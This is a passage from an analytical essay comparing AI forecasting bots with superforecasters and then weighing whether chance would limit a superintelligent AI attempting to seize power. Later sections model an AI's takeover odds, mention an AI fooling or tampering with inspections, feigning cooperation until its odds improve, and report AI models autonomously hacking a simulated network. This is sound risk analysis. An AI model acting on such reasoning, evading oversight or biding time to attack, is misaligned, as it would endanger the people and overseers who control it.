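ForecastBench, a benchmark that Tetlock's Forecasting Research Institute runs, turns Brier scores into an index by subtracting the square root of the average score from 1 and multiplying by 100. A forecaster who is always certain and always right gets 100, and one who says 50% every time gets 50. Harford gives the typical superforecaster 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and language models without special tuning just over 61. He correctly notes that all of them are much closer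 to the dart-throwing chimp than to perfection. But if the events are partly random, nobody can reach 100, so the gap between 69 and 100 doesn't show how much forecasters could still improve.

Even the human score on this index changes. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that the superforecasters' published score on half of the benchmark fell by 4.7 points in four months, although they had made their forecasts on one day in July 2024. The benchmark rescales scores by the difficulty of its current questions, which had become harder.

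The forecasting website Metaculus uses logarithms instead. To compare bots with professionals on a yes-or-no question, it takes the probability each side gave to what happened, subtracts the natural logarithm of the professionals' probability from that of the bots', and multiplies by 100. An average of −20 means that where the professionals gave 60% to the eventual outcome, the bots typically gave about 49%.

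### Bots against professionals

Metaculus has run a series of tournaments between bots and ten professional forecasters. Each bot is a program that searches for news and gets a probability from one or more language models. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the quarter, and the professionals answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus formed a team of the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals had not answered, so a bot couldn't get into the team through luck on the shared questions. It also hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. For a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

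*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the whole series. A score of zero would mean the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the professionals were more accurate.

| Season | Bot team's average score per question | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
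| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

In mid-2025, the prediction that AI wouldn't pass trained humans looked very safe, because the bots had, if anything, fallen further behind over a year in which language models improved a great deal. Most of the gap then closed within about nine months. The last result has a p-value of 0.935 (the table's margin of error is calculated from it), so two equally good teams would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

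Individual professionals still did better than individual bots. In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals ranked above every bot, down from nine in spring, and professionals took six of the top ten places. Bots gain a lot from pooling, provided the pool contains only good ones. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professional team, while a team of ten bots scored −1.25. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is mainly about teams, so comparing teams is the fairer test.

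A hundred questions is too few to say which team is better. The margin of error for spring implies a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. By the repetition formula, measuring the gap to within one point would take about 1,300 questions. The professionals scored higher on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots also did better than the professionals on questions that asked for a number and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, though Metaculus warns that these samples are small.

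The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots, has only about fifty questions. In spring 2026 humans finished first and second, and a bot from the startup Preseen came third. According to Astral Codex Ten, Metaculus's forecasters then gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup. A bot won it in September, and Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that no AI had done so before.

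The winner of a short contest with many entrants is nearly always lucky as well as skilled. Midway through the summer, only two humans and two bots from the spring top ten were in the top ten again, and one of Preseen's bots had dropped to 40th. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, says the Cup is more like an exhibition than a stringent head-to-head test, even though he works with Preseen. But he notes that on 20 August bots held five of the top ten places, which is harder to attribute to one lucky entry.

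### The dispute over ForecastBench

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come automatically from data series such as share prices and conflict records, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A test of whether the best system, from the company Cassi AI, differed from them in accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41. That system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers these the better test of human-like skill because they often call for judgment about one-off events, while data questions suit machines that can look up many numbers. It adds that the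 results fit parity better than an AI lead.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disagreed a week later. Its response, *Not So Fast*, mainly objects that the machines are being compared with human forecasts that all date from July 2024. The superforecasters made those forecasts largely alone and with little updating, although teams that discuss and revise their forecasts do better than individuals. The institute adjusts for the difference in questions, but concedes that the adjustment gets less reliable over time. Good Judgment also objects that many "market questions", such as whether a month will be the warmest July on record, are really data questions.

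Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the answer, but its point about the human baseline is right. That point weakens the claim of parity less than it did in July, though. Good Judgment cited the Metaculus tournaments, where the professionals had always led "by a large margin", but *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), published in September, reports that the margin fell to 1.25 points in the spring. Those tournaments use fresh human forecasts on the same questions the bots answer, and pool ten people's answers. They don't meet every objection, since taking the median of ten forecasts isn't the same as having the forecasters discuss the questions, and the questions are all short-term.

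AI forecasters may also do well by copying the market. ForecastBench shows each forecaster the current price on a market question, and a price of 36 cents on a one-dollar bet amounts to a forecast of 36%. The forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times experiment on interest-rate decisions by the US central bank, the Federal Reserve. The AI system only matched the market, and its explanations show that it relied heavily on market data. Before the cut of September 2025, the superforecasters said 100%, the market was in the low 90s and the AI dipped below 90%. The superforecasters deserve credit for that forecast, but a single decision proves little, and 100% would have earned the worst possible score if the Fed hadn't cut.

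Dominus calculated that submitting the given market price as the forecast would score 70.93 on the market half of the benchmark. The institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than forecasting 50% every time. With the price they scored 68.1, still less than copying it would have scored. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None did significantly better once Dominus allowed for some entries beating it by luck.

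Copying therefore explains much of the leaderboard but probably not the top. Cassi's system scored 5.67 points above the copier, and the superforecasters scored 4.67 above it. People were already arguing about these two entries, and when each is tested separately, both beat the market by more than luck would easily explain. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and one wrote that the current price of 36% was "about right". Still, their lead over the market rests on just 57 questions. About half of the market questions had a price within five points of 0 or 100%. On such questions a superb forecaster and a good one give nearly the same answer, which makes parity easier to reach on a benchmark full of them.

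### A ceiling, or a line still being crossed

If the best AI systems and the best humans are now about equally good, both may have reached the limit that chance sets. But the machines could also still be improving and happen to be passing the human level in 2026, as they would have to at some point if they kept improving steadily.

The latest results don't show which of these two explanations is right. The bot team's score improved by one point between spring and summer, but the margin of error on that change runs from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 8. In the nine months before, the bots had gained about 2 points a month. At that pace they would have been about 7 points ahead by the summer, which is just outside the margin of error for their actual score. This is a hint that progress has slowed. But the number of points lost to an error grows roughly with the square of the error,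 so a forecaster who halves an error recovers three quarters of the lost points, and halving it again recovers much less. Scores should therefore level off somewhat even if the bots keep improving at the same rate.

The disagreements between the teams also show that at least one of them was short of the limit. Two teams at the limit would both give the true chance, so they would agree on every question. These teams' scores typically differed by as much as if one had said 50% and the other 60%. The shortfall may be small, though. If the true chance was 55%, each of those forecasts would lose only about half a point per question.

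Agreement among forecasters wouldn't prove that they had reached the limit, because forecasters who read the same news can make the same mistakes. Alexander asked two AI systems for the chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. One gave 7% and the other 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The true chance may be in that range, or all three may have relied on similar evidence and missed the same thing.

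Some of the bots' errors aren't due to chance. In 2025 de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on political questions, but he has since changed his mind. He notes that the bots still can't open some web pages that people can read, and are sometimes overconfident or make errors in probability. He expects them to improve as developers fix these faults. They already do research that few people would have the patience for. For one Cup question, Preseen's bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from the election board's PDFs. Research like this leaves less to luck when the information exists.

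In his July post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that he had thought about this forecast longer than any of Narayanan and Kapoor's others without finding a decisive refutation. He proposed a test. If AI reaches the level of the best humans at forecasting and then levels off, there may be something special about the human level, and Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion. If it keeps improving far beyond the human maximum, we should expect the same in other skills. He thought we would have a good idea of the answer by mid-2027 and a decisive one by mid-2028.

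If bots pull well ahead of professional teams, the prediction is wrong. But if they level off, chance might not be the reason, because language models learn from human writing and many forecasting bots start from prices that human traders set. A bot that relies on human forecasts could stay near the human level even if a better forecast were possible.

### What has happened since July

The earlier verdict was that AI forecasters and the best humans were "too close to clearly tell apart". By November, Alexander (2026) was writing in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "equal or beat" the best humans on traditional questions, citing ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup. Wilson's summer results, published twelve days later, support "equal" more than "beat". Alexander also estimates that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised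 systems. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026 to replace the 2024 baseline.

AI may already forecast company earnings better than analysts do. In *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, Roberts (2026) compared forecasts by the startup Samaya with analysts' estimates, and the AI won 40 of 50 comparisons. Luck alone would produce a result this lopsided about once in 84,000 tries. But companies like to beat the published estimates, so the estimates tend to be low, and raising them a little might be enough to win many of these comparisons. The result also doesn't contradict the prediction, which is about geopolitics rather than earnings.

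Forecasts of AI progress fit less well with the idea that experts are near the limit. Alexander writes that the top forecasters, human and machine, have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. Irreducible error should make forecasts sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so errors that keep going in the same direction are at least partly avoidable. But a few years of one trend may count as little more than a single surprise, and Alexander reports that some experts don't think there is a problem.

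About a year before Alexander's post, the institute also found that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. One example is how likely a stock market crash would be if a particular party won an election. The experts Alexander spoke to thought that the machines were still behind top superforecasters. A strategist choosing between plans needs answers to conditional questions, so parity on ordinary forecasts could overstate how useful the machines are in a conflict.

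To study such questions, the institute is using Freeciv, a copy of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on as many times as they like to see how often each outcome happens. This gives them *p*, which is missing from every real forecasting contest. With it, they can separate the irreducible error from the forecaster's own, and could measure how far humans and machines each are from the limit. The game is simpler than the real world, so a forecaster near the limit in Freeciv might still be far from it in politics.

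## Judging whether chance would blunt a large intelligence advantage

Unlike forecasters, who only have to say what will happen, an AI that tried to take power from people would have to act against opponents who fight back, perhaps over many years. Several writers think chance would limit such an AI much as the cards limit a poker player, so being far cleverer than everyone else would help it less than we might expect.

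### Planning further ahead than anyone can see

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, accept that AI will surpass people at many jobs, including programming and hacking, but doubt that extra intelligence helps as much with long-range plans. They sketch a curve of how forecasting errors grow with time. For events a few days or weeks away, an elaborate model with plenty of data can beat a simple one by a wide margin. Further ahead, even the best forecaster's errors become as large as those of a simple rule such as "expect the historical average". Anyone can follow that rule, so extra skill gives no advantage beyond that point. Weather forecasts behave this way, and Barak and Edelman think economic forecasts do too, but their curve is an illustration and was not fitted to data.

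One view places engineering, law and medicine in the middle of the curve, where skill helps, and running a company or a country near the far end, where it helps less. On this view, an AI engineer should be worth more than an AI chief executive. An AI executive might propose a strategy that, like a queen sacrifice in chess, makes sense only after you have checked every possible reply. The board would have to trust it for years, and a surprise could spoil the plan at any point. If a plan has 20 steps and each independently has a 95% chance of going as expected, the whole plan has only a 36% chance of doing so.

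Long plans are also hard to learn. Suppose an AI gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end. About 35% of its attempts will get through 10 steps, but only about 1 in 38,000 will get through 100. Game-playing programs can go back to an earlier position and try something else, which nobody can do with a real company.

People would also have AI systems of their own. Barak and Edelman compare an AI that pursues long-term goals with people who use AI for short, checkable tasks. If intelligence helps little with long-range planning, the two sides should be fairly evenly matched.

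Their main evidence about people comes from the Swedish army's entrance tests, which Dal Bó and colleagues matched to men's later careers.

| Occupation | Average test score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
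| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean. They also think companies that pay their executives so much would hire cleverer ones if that helped.

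### What the Swedish scores can't show

Critics reply that leaders would have modest intelligence scores even if intelligence helped a lot, as long as other things helped too. Suppose intelligence is one of ten independent traits that count equally towards running a large firm. People three standard deviations above the mean in overall suitability would average only 0.95 standard deviations above the mean on each trait, close to the 0.85 in the table. By the same formula, a candidate ten standard deviations above the mean in intelligence and average in the other nine traits would be more suitable than 999 people in a thousand. Nobody knows whether the formula holds so far outside the human range, but the Swedish scores don't extend that far either.

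The scores also rise with firm size, from 0.4 to 0.85. Running a larger firm presumably means planning for more people over a longer time, so extra intelligence should matter less there on Barak and Edelman's account. But larger firms can be choosier, which may explain the rise.

Another objection is to the curve itself. Weather keeps returning to the same range of states, so the historical average is a good guide to the distant future, but money, knowledge and technology accumulate. A plan to acquire more computers and allies is useful in most possible futures, so it doesn't depend on forecasting a particular one. Barak has answered that the predictable part of the future consists of simple trends, which simple rules capture well, and that complicated rules suffer more from noise. That may be true, but a simple plan can still favour the side that carries it out much better.

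An AI with no advantage in long plans could also rely on short ones. Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel at hacking and technological research, and either could bring an AI money, computing power or weapons within weeks. They reply that people would have AI hackers and engineers too, and could use them to write software with mathematically proven security. The dispute is then about whether the defenders' tools would be as good as the attacker's and whether people would install them in time, rather than about the limits of planning. One reader commented under their essay that an AI needs to find only one kind of elaborate strategy that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every kind.

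### Noise and resources

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes two separate arguments in *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, an essay for his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective. He assumes for the sake of argument that an AI is a hundred times smarter than people at every problem they solve.

He argues that as strategy games become more complex, small uncertainties grow, the data needed for predictions become scarcer, and intelligence often matters less. Some problems may also have no shortcut for anyone to find. He asks how an AI could conquer the world if it can't predict next week's weather. But as in the earlier dispute about pinball, a player who can keep correcting the ball's path doesn't need a long forecast.

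His other argument is about resources and does not depend on luck. Even a superintelligence would lose at chess if it had only a king and pawns. He thinks a 30-second delay at the start of the computer strategy game StarCraft would probably let the best human players beat a superintelligence consistently. He compares an AI facing humanity to a StarCraft player with a single worker unit on a map covered with enemy bases. He reports no StarCraft games, so the 30 seconds is a guess, and the experiments with chess programs playing without a queen show how unreliable such guesses are. Still, an AI with no money, allies or access to computers might be in a position that no player could win.

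The arguments from luck and from resources work against each other, because noise helps whichever side is behind. If Hoel's resource argument is right and people start with far more resources than the AI, they are the favourites, and more noise improves the AI's chances. In the ratio form, a side outmatched ten to one wins only 1% of the time when the exponent *r* is 2, but 33% when more noise lowers *r* to 0.3.

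Resources can also change hands. One of Hoel's readers thinks people are more likely to hand decisions over to AI gradually, until they can't manage without it. People would then be the side with few resources. Another reader points to the word "consistently" in Hoel's claim that no strategy can consistently conquer the world. Genghis Khan and Alexander the Great didn't need a strategy that would work every time, although both started with substantial resources.

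Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people are already near the limit set by chance does not extend to war. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they leave out military AI because it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics that need deeper analysis.

### Mistakes that nobody else can predict

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone, don't claim that it would know everything. In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine advanced aliens estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. The aliens would get the number wrong, but we couldn't say whether their estimate was too high or too low, because they would already have allowed for anything we might think of.

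One forecaster is efficient relative to another if the second can't predict how the first will be mistaken. The stock market is efficient relative to most people. Prices are often wrong, but someone who buys Nintendo shares because he likes the Super Mario games knows nothing that other traders haven't already used. The same idea applies to actions. If Carlsen makes a chess move that looks like a blunder, an ordinary player should assume that he saw something they missed. Carlsen is not efficient relative to the chess engine Stockfish, which can find his mistakes. The skill gap has to be large, because an opponent who is only somewhat better than you will sometimes make a mistake that you can see.

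A superintelligence's relative efficiency, meaning that we can't find its mistakes, gives us good reason to distrust any defence that depends on it overlooking something obvious. But it doesn't remove luck. In Rando-chess, where a die sometimes reverses the result, a club player who can't find any of Carlsen's mistakes still wins about one game in six. People who rely on chance to protect them aren't claiming to be cleverer than the AI, so relative efficiency doesn't refute their argument.

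It does weaken Hoel's further claim that a superintelligence would know it couldn't win and so wouldn't try. If he is right about the odds, a competent AI won't attack, so an attack should make people suspect that their estimate of the odds was wrong. As with Gartzke's wars, the contests that happen will tend to be those in which somebody has misjudged.

### A limit needn't be near the human level

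In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, first written in 2016, Sotala accepts that prediction has limits, quoting the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that beyond some point in the future uncertainty dominates and more computing power doesn't help. But Sotala finds no reason to think humans are close to that point. In Tetlock's forecasting project, the superforecasters predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days away, probably without considering vastly more factors. This shows that most people are some way from the limit, but not how much the superforecasters could be improved on.

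Sotala's case that there is room to predict better than people do rests on how few factors people can consider at once. According to the psychologist Gary Klein, a person imagining how events will unfold can usually handle about three causes and six steps. One expert Klein interviewed predicted fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism, using only inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate. But he expected unemployment to rise faster than it did, because he hadn't allowed for the government's reluctance to close unproductive factories. Computer models can track thousands of variables, and an AI that could build such models as flexibly as people imagine events might miss fewer factors of this kind. However, more variables don't always improve a forecast, especially when there is little data to show how they interact.

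How random an outcome seems also depends on the observer. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed better theories, though the weather was no less chaotic afterward. Sotala also cites Kahneman and Klein, who describe poker and warfare as uncertain but learnable, since the best moves reliably improve a player's chances.

Other parts of his evidence also suggest a limit on AI. People develop expertise where they get quick and clear feedback, as weather forecasters and chess players do. Intelligence analysts rarely find out whether they were right, so experience helps them much less. An AI would have the same trouble learning to overthrow governments, because it would get few chances to practise. It could practise in simulations, but these would help only to the extent that they resembled real governments.

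In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI forecasting group AI Futures accepts that some forecasting error is irreducible but sees no reason to place the limit at the human level. It compares assuming that the best forecasters so far are the best possible to seeing that the fastest human runs 25 miles an hour and concluding that nothing can go faster. It also concedes that forecasting is one of the more plausible areas for people to be near the limit. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) adds the example of predicting protein shapes, where human methods levelled off at about 40% accuracy and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. But proteins don't change their shape to defeat a prediction, so this example is less informative about war.

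### Five questions about the noise

These arguments are easier to weigh for a particular kind of conflict than for conflict in general. How much chance protects people depends on whether better information could reduce the randomness, how many attempts the AI gets, who chooses the kind of contest, how close people already are to the best possible play, and how bad a loss would be for them.

Some of the luck in war comes from ignorance. Clausewitz's commander gambles because his reports of the enemy are unreliable, and an AI that could read the enemy's messages would gamble less. Chaos is harder to remove, and randomness that an opponent adds deliberately is the hardest. Suppose an AI's plot must go undiscovered for 20 days, and its operators roll dice each morning to decide whether to run an inspection that would reveal it. If the chance of an inspection is one in ten each day, the plot has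 a 12% chance of surviving. The AI can't predict the dice however intelligent it is, but it may be able to fool the inspectors or tamper with the inspection.

### One attempt or ten

Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of success each time it tries to seize power. Over ten independent attempts, it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once, because the chance that all ten fail is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. If people discover the first failed attempt and shut the AI down, its chance stays at 20%. Between these cases, its chance depends on how likely it is to be able to try again after a failure.

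| Chance that the AI can try again after a failure | Chance of success within ten attempts |
|---|---|
| 100% | 89% |
| 90% | 69% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 0% | 20% |

Repeated attempts may not be independent. If a plan depends on a weakness that has only a one-in-five chance of existing, trying it ten times doesn't improve the odds. An AI that learned from each failure could have better odds the next time, but people could also learn from the failure and get better at stopping the AI.

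Shutting down one AI also doesn't stop the others. If ten companies each had a system with an independent 20% chance of success, and each system tried once, the chance that at least one would succeed would again be 89%. To prevent further attempts, all ten companies would have to learn of the first failure and act on it before the next system tried. The defenders' ability to detect failed attempts and respond may therefore matter as much as the AI's odds on a single attempt.

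### Choosing a quieter field

An AI would have little reason to fight where luck matters most. In early modern battles, by Hwang's estimate, even an army ten times as large as its opponent had only an 83% chance of winning. An attack on a computer network may involve much less luck, because software usually responds to the same input in the same way. An attacker can test an idea, see why it failed and try another.

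In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published a test of such an attack, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a simulated company network, the hardest the institute had built. According to the technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), security reviewers had checked the design and nobody had planted a way in. Both OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run, while an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

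Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools.

The conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. If the same error helped in all 12 runs, the runs are less informative than attacks on 12 different networks would be. Even without that problem, a model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding in all 12.

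The results are still hard to reconcile with the idea that luck severely limits what skill can achieve in hacking. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, was the first to complete an easier simulated attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and finished 22 of the 32 steps on average. By the end of the year, other models were beating a harder network every time, so much of what might have looked like bad luck in the seven failures was probably a lack of skill.

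Defenders could make chance matter more. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, and each step has a 5% chance of alerting a security team that then locks the attacker out. An attacker who never makes a technical mistake will finish only 19% of the time, and may not get another try after a failure. But the risk depends partly on skill, and a more careful attacker who lowered it to 1% per step would finish 72% of the time. The Zero Energy test didn't measure this risk because nobody was there to raise the alarm.

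An AI that had taken over a computer network and stolen money and data would still need people or machines to act for it to take over a country. It might then face the slower and less predictable politics that Barak and Edelman have in mind. How much it would have to deal with those politics depends on how much people already let computers control.

### How much room is left above people

How much chance would blunt an intelligence advantage differs between fields, as it does between backgammon and chess. In forecasting, the best AI systems and the best people are now roughly level, and the results don't yet show whether this is the limit. In hacking, AI systems still seem to be improving fast. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he had expected Zero Energy to "hold for a lot longer".

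Nobody has measured how much chance limits strategic skill in war and politics. Military history only has battles between human commanders, so it can't show how much better a stronger strategist would do, just as poker records couldn't before Libratus. New weapons have also changed how wars are fought, so an AI that invented its own might do better than the best possible strategy with existing weapons. Those weapons would give it an advantage in resources as well as skill, and the estimates from past battles don't cover that.

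### What the odds mean to the side that loses

Even with a hard cap on how often the stronger side wins, the weaker side can be in a terrible position. Suppose noise reduces a superintelligence's chance of victory from 99% to 83%, the cap in Rando-chess. People's chance of keeping control would rise from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 6, which is much higher but still so low that nobody should want to enter the contest.

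A low probability can also be unacceptable. The 20% chance in the example above is slightly higher than the one-in-six chance of dying in a round of Russian roulette. Chess players can play again after a loss, and defeated countries sometimes recover, but if people permanently lost control to an AI, they would have no further chances for their luck to even out. Whether a takeover would be permanent is a separate question, but the worse and more lasting the loss, the less reassuring it is merely to make it less likely.

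### Would uncertain odds deter an AI?

Barak and Edelman list deterrence among the ways people prevent bad behaviour, along with making it harder and teaching better values. An AI that might lose everything has a reason not to attack, so chance might protect people even if the AI would probably win.

Whether luck would deter a much more intelligent AI from attacking depends on what the AI expects if it does nothing. If it values victory at 100, a failed attempt at 0 and peaceful coexistence at 90, it gains by attacking only if its chance of winning is above 90%. If luck capped that chance at 83%, that would deter it. If coexistence is worth only 5, perhaps because the AI expects people to replace it soon, a 6% chance is enough, so the same cap would not deter it.

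One of Hoel's readers thinks most AIs would be in the first position. Staying alive is much easier than conquering the world, and a safe niche would give an AI most of what it needed at little risk. This seems plausible for an AI with modest wants. But an AI that valued every extra resource equally might see the niche as almost worthless compared with the whole world, and try to conquer it despite a small chance of success.

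Poor odds today may also lead an AI to wait. If it has a 20% chance of winning now and expects a 60% chance next year, it has a reason to cooperate until then. People might mistake this cooperation for a sign that the AI does not want to attack. The delay would help them only if they used it to improve their defences faster than the AI's position improved.

Not every AI will judge its odds correctly. Suppose ten systems each have a 20% chance of winning and would attack only if they thought it was above 30%. If their estimates scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 10 points, each has about a 16% chance of overestimating its odds enough to attack. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one attacks is about 82%, even though none would attack if it knew its true odds.
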